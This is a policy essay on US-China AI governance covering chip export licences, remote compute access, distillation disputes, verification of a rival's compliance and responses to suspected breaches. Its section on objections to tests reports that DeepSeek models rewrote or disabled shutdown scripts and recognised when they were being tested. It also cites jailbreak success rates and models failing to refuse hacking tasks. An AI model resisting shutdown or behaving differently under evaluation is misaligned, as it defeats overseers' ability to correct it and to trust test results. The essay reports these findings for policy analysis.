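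The Montreal Protocol shows that trade restrictions on non-members can work in practice as well as in theoretical models. It restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that didn't join, and every country eventually joined.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Emissions add up, so a climate club whose members produce nine-tenths of the world's emissions can address most of the problem. But one developer outside an AI club could release a dangerous model and undo much of the club's work. Members of a climate club can also estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but outsiders can't see how carefully a laboratory tests its models.

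A rival outside an AI regime could also retaliate. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics, and its October 2025 threat to restrict them helped bring Washington to a trade truce. A chip ban also weakens the longer it is used, because it encourages the target to make its own chips, whereas a tariff can stay in place for decades.

A country that ignores a climate agreement saves money, but one that ignores an AI agreement might gain a military lead, which a tariff of a few per cent would not offset. But a runaway model could also hurt the country that built it, and a government that believed this would need much less persuading than a polluter does. Most of the disagreement about what to offer China, or what China should offer the United States, is about whether the two governments believe it or could come to believe it in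 time.

### Three policies for AI

The British government made the case for bringing rivals in early when it invited China to Bletchley in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. On this view, early entry concedes little because the rules are still soft, and a state that helps to write a rule is more likely to keep it. It also holds that if governments waited until China qualified, its companies and officials would already have settled into their own habits. Some Chinese scholars argue similarly. In a statement collected by MIRI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called in 2025 for the two countries to build trust so that they could address existential risks from AI.

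Supporters of a strong club think easy terms waste the one advantage the leading states have. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and gain a clear lead. It would then offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a widening group of countries that supported its strategy, until even its rivals were better off accepting the bargain. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version closer to Nordhaus's in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards, and members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI had been used to make them. A rival could join at any time by meeting the standards.

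The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects both courses as too weak for the danger it expects. Its researchers think that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that whoever builds one first with anything like today's methods will probably cause human extinction, so a lead for the democracies would only affect who caused it. A treaty its researchers drafted in 2025 would have the United States and China lead a halt. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what frontier models already use, and move large groups of AI chips to places that inspectors could monitor. Without this monitoring, each government could suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

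MIRI cites the Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing would be willing to coordinate. At Davos in January 2025, for instance, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". The statements show that some senior officials are concerned about AI. But Ding and others mostly call for discussion under the United Nations, and none of the statements offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese data centre. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, reports that officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while China's technology and policy circles are sceptical but do not reject the idea outright.

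| Policy | What it assumes about China | What it assumes about time | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring rivals in early on easy terms | Officials will accept more once they take part | There are enough years for habits to form | China keeps the benefits and accepts nothing further |
| Build a strong club, then admit others on conditions | It wants what the club has and can't soon make it | The club's lead lasts longer than the negotiation | China catches up, or the race for a lead causes the disaster |
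| Accept only a binding, verified agreement | It would admit inspectors if it understood the danger | Inspectors' tools and a treaty are ready before the dangerous systems | Nothing restrains either country while they negotiate |

Each policy makes similar assumptions about the United States. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and a Chinese negotiator would be right to ask why it would ratify a binding AI treaty.

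The slow progress of the maritime talks and the seismologists' trials is some evidence against relying on early entry alone. The club policy depends on a lead of unknown length and gives China little reason to restrain itself in the meantime. MIRI's policy would achieve the most if it succeeded but nothing if it failed, so its supporters need to explain what to do during the years of negotiation.

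The three positions are less opposed than their supporters suggest, because most of the disagreement is about what to ask for in return. An incident channel gives up almost no leverage, and all three camps could accept one now. It also makes no sense to withhold a report template until China accepts inspections. The hard choices concern things that China badly wants and that would also strengthen its military or its AI companies. I would offer those only in return for conduct that outsiders can check, and I would provide them gradually.

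### Chip licences

Chips would be the most obvious thing to offer, but the United States has already eased access to some of them for other reasons. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), from the Commerce Department's export licensing arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Sellers must show that American customers won't go short, that an American laboratory has tested the chips, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what they sell in the United States. Buyers must keep out unauthorised users. The policy sets no safety requirements for the models that buyers will train.

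Beijing then declined many of the chips it was offered. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. Treasury Secretary Bessent attributed the shortage of orders to China's wish to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne.

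Chinese companies still want the chips. According to the same Reuters report from November, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. So the companies would welcome a licence that their government regards as a trap. If an American negotiator offered more H200s, the offer would appeal to companies such as Alibaba, but the concession sought in return has to come from Beijing.

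Newer chips, or the machines for making them, would probably interest Beijing more, but they would also give more help to China's military and to the frontier training that a safety regime may limit. Chips can't be taken back once delivered, so if Washington ever trades them for safety measures, it should send them in batches, each after a visible step such as a published safety framework or a test of the incident channel.

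### Remote computing access

Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. A Chinese company can train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything, and the data centre can cut off the company's access the same day.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to AI chips. Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to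 send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

The rule closes a gap in the controls, but Washington could also use its licences in bargaining. It could license supervised rental to a Chinese developer that agreed to have an independent institute test its model before release. The data centre's operator would know how much computing the customer used, which would help with verification. Chinese companies may not want to train their best models on machines whose owners answer to Washington, and ending access would not take away a model already trained. Even so, renting out computing is a better way to deliver benefits in stages than shipping chips.

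The controls have already become mixed up with diplomacy. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). If so, Washington made a concession to keep relations calm and got no safety measure in return.

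Congress limits what American negotiators can promise. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences. Beijing will discount an American offer that the next vote could cancel, much as American negotiators discount Chinese pledges that depend on the state of relations. An offer the president can fulfil within months is worth more to both sides than one that depends on years of goodwill.

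### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly use it to make a small, cheap model imitate a large one of their own. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models. The owners' terms restrict using those models to build competitors.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MiniMax and Z.AI (under its earlier name, Zhipu) had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

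China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The exchange came less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the incident alert system in New York. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to offset the shortage of chips.

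Distillation weakens the club policy because a country that can copy a model's abilities by querying it has less need to bargain for chips. It can also create a direct safety risk, whether or not the copying was theft, because the copy may acquire the model's knowledge of biology or hacking without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Negotiators could therefore leave the commercial quarrel to courts and trade officials and look for a narrower safety rule. Companies in both countries could promise to test any model distilled from a frontier model, whoever owns the original, for a short list of dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. In return, American developers could sell supervised access to Chinese companies that sign up under their own names, which would give those companies less reason to use disguised accounts. The rule would not require Beijing to admit that distillation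 is wrong or Washington to concede that it is allowed. American companies would dislike selling to competitors they accuse of copying, and would probably want the right to close an account as soon as they saw signs of large-scale distillation.

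## Checking a partial participant and responding when commitments slip

A rule that companies must test a distilled model before publishing it is useful only if other countries can tell whether the companies did so. A partial participant usually hasn't agreed to inspections, so its rivals must rely on what they can learn from outside. They also need a plan for responding to evidence that suggests a violation but doesn't prove one.

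### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model once its developer publishes the weights. Governments can find large data centres in satellite images and trace many chip purchases through sales records. They usually can't see what the chips are computing, how a company uses a model it hasn't released, or what an army does with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible checks, rates secret internal models as harder to monitor than public ones.

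This lets the United States learn more about China's AI models than China can learn about American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, while the strongest American models are available only as online services. Chinese testers can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, but testing it reveals little about OpenAI's best models. Beijing could fairly ask for supervised access to American models before it accepts a regime whose checks depend on downloading them.

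It may also get harder for the United States to assess Chinese models. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before releasing any weights, the company will remove its external filters and test the model for harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless its analysis shows a margin of safety, and it doesn't promise to publish that analysis in full. The policy would make DeepSeek's most dangerous models harder to misuse but also harder for outsiders to check. Other governments should welcome the restraint and ask for access to test the models DeepSeek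 withholds.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

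In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On a well-known public science benchmark, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private CAISI benchmark, in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

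CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more relevant to a safety regime. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it didn't depend on Z.ai for access. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. SaferAI, a non-profit, reported that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that state a bad purpose, which seems likely.

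Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and CAISI dated its report 8 July, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could have copied them. Kimi K3 was tested sooner. Moonshot opened the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American testers, came out on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and Kimi K3's hosting setup limited the testers to a few benchmarks.

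A rival that won't accept inspectors might still promise a fixed gap, perhaps 30 days, between offering a model online and publishing its weights. A gap of a few days was enough for a useful warning. Chinese companies already do something similar by choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards.

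### Objections to the tests

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. When CAISI released the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece. He objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce its private benchmarks, and that CAISI had checked the answers for Chinese propaganda but not for American bias. He also said CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, which is wrong, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, an open model. Hartford makes models with their refusals removed, so he isn't neutral either.

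His point about private benchmarks is hard to address, because keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training on them. CAISI reduced the problem in the V4 Pro test by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to show it had set up the model correctly. Letting an outside auditor see the questions would help further.

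Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses, which is the best reply to the charge of bias. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess a later version of V4 Pro but could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers kept adapting their jailbreaks. The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases without external filters and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia also judged the model's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open and closed models, which agrees with CAISI's view that DeepSeek trails the frontier.

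Small changes to a test can alter such figures substantially. Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was near, but in only 2 per cent when testers told it to allow the shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Concordia warned that its model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that behaves differently when it notices a test could mislead any tester. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised the same concern about Chinese models in a joint report with another committee.

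CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so the results understate how easily people could misuse the downloaded model. An "inherently capable" clause like the one described earlier would require tests on a version without refusals.

### Finding chips and data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification of an AI agreement into three jobs: watching the chips in declared sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden sites. They expect the third to fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller sites look much like other buildings.

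A rough calculation shows how much someone could do below that limit. The treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the ban in about a month:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Those chips would need about 1 megawatt, a tenth of what satellites can reliably spot. A higher limit on training would be easier to verify, but it would permit more dangerous models.

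Sales records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and one per cent of those would be enough for the largest site that satellites might miss. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI had located held 15 per cent of the total, though it had looked only for large ones.

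A government that wanted to hide a training site would probably choose an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries are normal and staff attract no notice. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that submerged sites are technically possible, but that repairing the hardware during a long training run would be extremely hard.

| Check | What it can reveal | Does it need the rival's consent? |
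|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | A model's abilities and how easily its refusals fail | No |
| Testing an online service | The same, with the company's filters on | No, but the company can close the account |
| Satellite and infrared images | Large data centres and their rough power use | No |
| Chip sales records | Who bought chips made abroad | No, but the rival's own factories are harder to track |
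| Spying and intercepted messages | Secret sites and projects | No |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Partly |
| Visits by inspectors | What is in a declared building | Yes |
| Recording a cluster's data traffic | Whether its work matches what the owner declared | Yes |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the owner described the run honestly | Yes |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats whistleblowers as a mixed case because they can come forward without their government's permission, but inspectors need permission to interview staff regularly. It also suggests that states with weak intelligence services could rely on other states' stronger services. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI draft, provides for inspectors but also depends on national intelligence. A country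 that shares intelligence may expose how it was gathered, which helps explain why public accusations often come late and without detail.

Politics is often a bigger obstacle than technology to checks that need consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary visits to data centres as possible today, although continuous monitoring that could defeat active deception is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, but finding undeclared chips would require other methods.

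Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was banned or a permitted type that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

### One large breach and many small ones

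Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing any single breach. If the chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one breach out of *n* is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

For five breaches this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and for ten it gives 89%. For a single breach it is 20%, however much harm the breach does.

Others therefore tend to notice repeated exports. If they detect the third shipment of missile parts, they can still try to stop later ones. But a large training run may need to succeed only once, and a government that learns of it afterwards can't take away the rival's knowledge of how to build the model.

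The difference also affects how large a penalty has to be. Suppose five exports are worth 1 unit each to the rival, and one secret training run is worth 5. A penalty deters only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of getting caught:

- Five exports: 5 ÷ 0.67 = 7.5 units
- One training run: 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 units

Few partial arrangements offer benefits so large that losing them would hurt that much. A designer who can't raise the chance of detection well above 20% shouldn't rely on such an arrangement to prevent a decisive secret breach.

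The 67% figure is also too high if the breaches are all hidden in the same way. Five shipments along the same undiscovered smuggling route might together have little more than a 20% chance of being detected. The same applies to a training run that lasts for months. Each month brings new deliveries and more staff who might talk, but a building that looked like a warehouse at the start will probably still look like one months later.

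### The cost of false alarms

A government could notice more breaches by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but it would also accuse honest rivals more often. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival cheats in a given year. An alarm follows in 20% of the years when it cheats, and in 5% of the years when it doesn't:

- Real alarms: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020
- False alarms: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

Only 31% of alarms (0.020 ÷ 0.065) are real. A government that ended the arrangement at every alarm would punish an honest rival more than twice as often as a cheat. Over five years, an honest rival would have a 23% chance of facing at least one false accusation, which gives it less reason to stay honest.

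Suppose a second, separate check confirms half of the real breaches and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. If it also indicates a breach, the chance that the rival cheated rises from 31% to 82% (0.010 ÷ 0.01225). A 31% chance is enough to justify asking a private question, which risks little, but taking away something valuable should usually wait for confirmation. Confident intelligence can be wrong, as it was when the United States searched the *Yinhe* for chemicals, and a public accusation is hard to withdraw.

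### Four steps for responding to a suspected breach

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a private commission in 1972 to discuss whether each was keeping its arms agreements. It settled several early questions quietly, but it couldn't force either side to answer. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defences didn't allow one. Moscow said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Six years would be too long for an AI arrangement, so each step in resolving a suspected violation needs a deadline.

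Suppose China has promised that its companies will test powerful models for hacking ability before publishing the weights. In return, Washington licenses supervised rental of American chips. A Chinese company then publishes a model without any test results.

1. Washington sends a private query to a named office in Beijing within three days. It identifies the model, quotes the relevant promise and asks for the test results within ten days. Neither side publishes the query.

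2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, experts meet within 30 days. Both sides run the agreed test on the published weights and compare results. If the company tested the model but forgot to publish, it publishes and the case ends.

3. If the company did no test, or Beijing won't answer, Washington suspends new rental licences for that company for 90 days. It names the act that will restore them. If the Chinese government ordered the release or protected the company, the suspension can cover other companies too.

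4. If breaches continue, either government can leave with written reasons and a notice period. The incident channel stays open, because a country needs warning of accidents even more when it has stopped trusting its rival.

A breach that can't be undone needs a faster response. If Washington learns on a Monday that a company will publish a dangerous model on Wednesday, the right first step is a phone call that same day.

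The procedure has to work in both directions. If an American company skips a promised test, China should also have a benefit it can suspend, such as quicker export licences for rare earths. Otherwise China can only complain or leave.

The two governments should settle the details while neither is accused of a breach. They need to agree which tests and evidence count, who answers a query, how long each step takes, how large a suspension can be and who can declare the matter closed. Otherwise, each government will choose the rule that suits it in each case.

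### Early signs of failure

Some arrangements fail because one side interprets its promise more and more narrowly. The clearest case in this history is China's claim that it had accepted the missile guidelines but not the annex. The first sign is usually a question about scope that nobody asked during the negotiations. In AI, a company's lawyers might ask whether a testing rule covers a smaller version of a model, or a version that another company has modified. The other government should ask for a written answer at once, because a dispute over wording is easier to settle before a company has built a product that depends on its own interpretation.

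Other commitments fail because companies do things their government didn't order and perhaps can't stop. Warning signs include late or vague answers to simple questions and ministries that refer every query to one another. A government that learns about releases from the news probably doesn't control them. The other side can test whether the government can't act or won't by asking it to take action against one named company by a certain date.

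An arrangement can also stop because of a dispute over another issue. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first nuclear arms control talks in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, announced that China had suspended discussion of another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The month before, Washington had approved a sale of drones and missiles worth about $360 million.

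Taiwan may have been only part of the reason. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, then the American under secretary for arms control, had told senators that China had declined a follow-up meeting and hadn't given a substantive response to American proposals. A government that gets little from a dialogue has less reason to keep other disputes from disrupting it. Yet four months after the suspension Xi agreed to the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, so Beijing had not ruled out all agreement on nuclear issues.

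The United States does this too, as when Carter set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Warning signs include postponed dates, more junior delegates and official remarks about the "atmosphere" for talks. A fight over tariffs may threaten the current AI dialogue more than one over Taiwan, because trade negotiators run the dialogue. The two governments could lower the risk by writing down which contacts will continue during a dispute, and by leaving routine work to engineers whose meetings attract no publicity.

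### Would either government carry out the treaty as written?

Western drafters often assume institutions that China doesn't have. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators independent enough to resist politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. They can clearly act against a powerful company when the leadership wants them to, but they are much less likely to report a breach the leadership wants to hide.

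Local officials can also undermine a commitment that the central government means to keep. In 2016, while Beijing was seriously trying to reduce pollution, some officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. The central government got better compliance when it sent its own inspection teams. Chinese cities compete for AI companies and data centres, so a mayor might protect a local developer from a rule that Beijing had sincerely accepted.

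This is a good reason to draft an agreement differently, but a weak reason to refuse to negotiate. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some civilian nuclear plants in China, even though the Chinese nuclear regulator isn't independent of the Party either. An AI agreement could name a central body with power over local governments and require it to produce evidence that outsiders can check, such as test results for every released model. The agreement shouldn't treat a certificate from a Chinese review board as proof, and Beijing needn't accept one from an American company's board.

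A Chinese negotiator has just as much reason to worry about American elections. The Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute CAISI that June. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

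American policy then moved back towards testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change. A month later the White House reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was either brief or partial. All but the first of these changes happened under one president.

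An American promise would be more believable if it were written into law, since a president can't repeal a law alone. California's reporting rules for AI developers, for instance, stayed in place while federal policy changed. Where only the executive can act, the agreement should specify the work, such as testing each frontier model before release, instead of naming an agency that the next administration may rename or close. It could also allow either country to suspend the matching benefit, without proving bad faith, if the other stops that work for more than 60 days.
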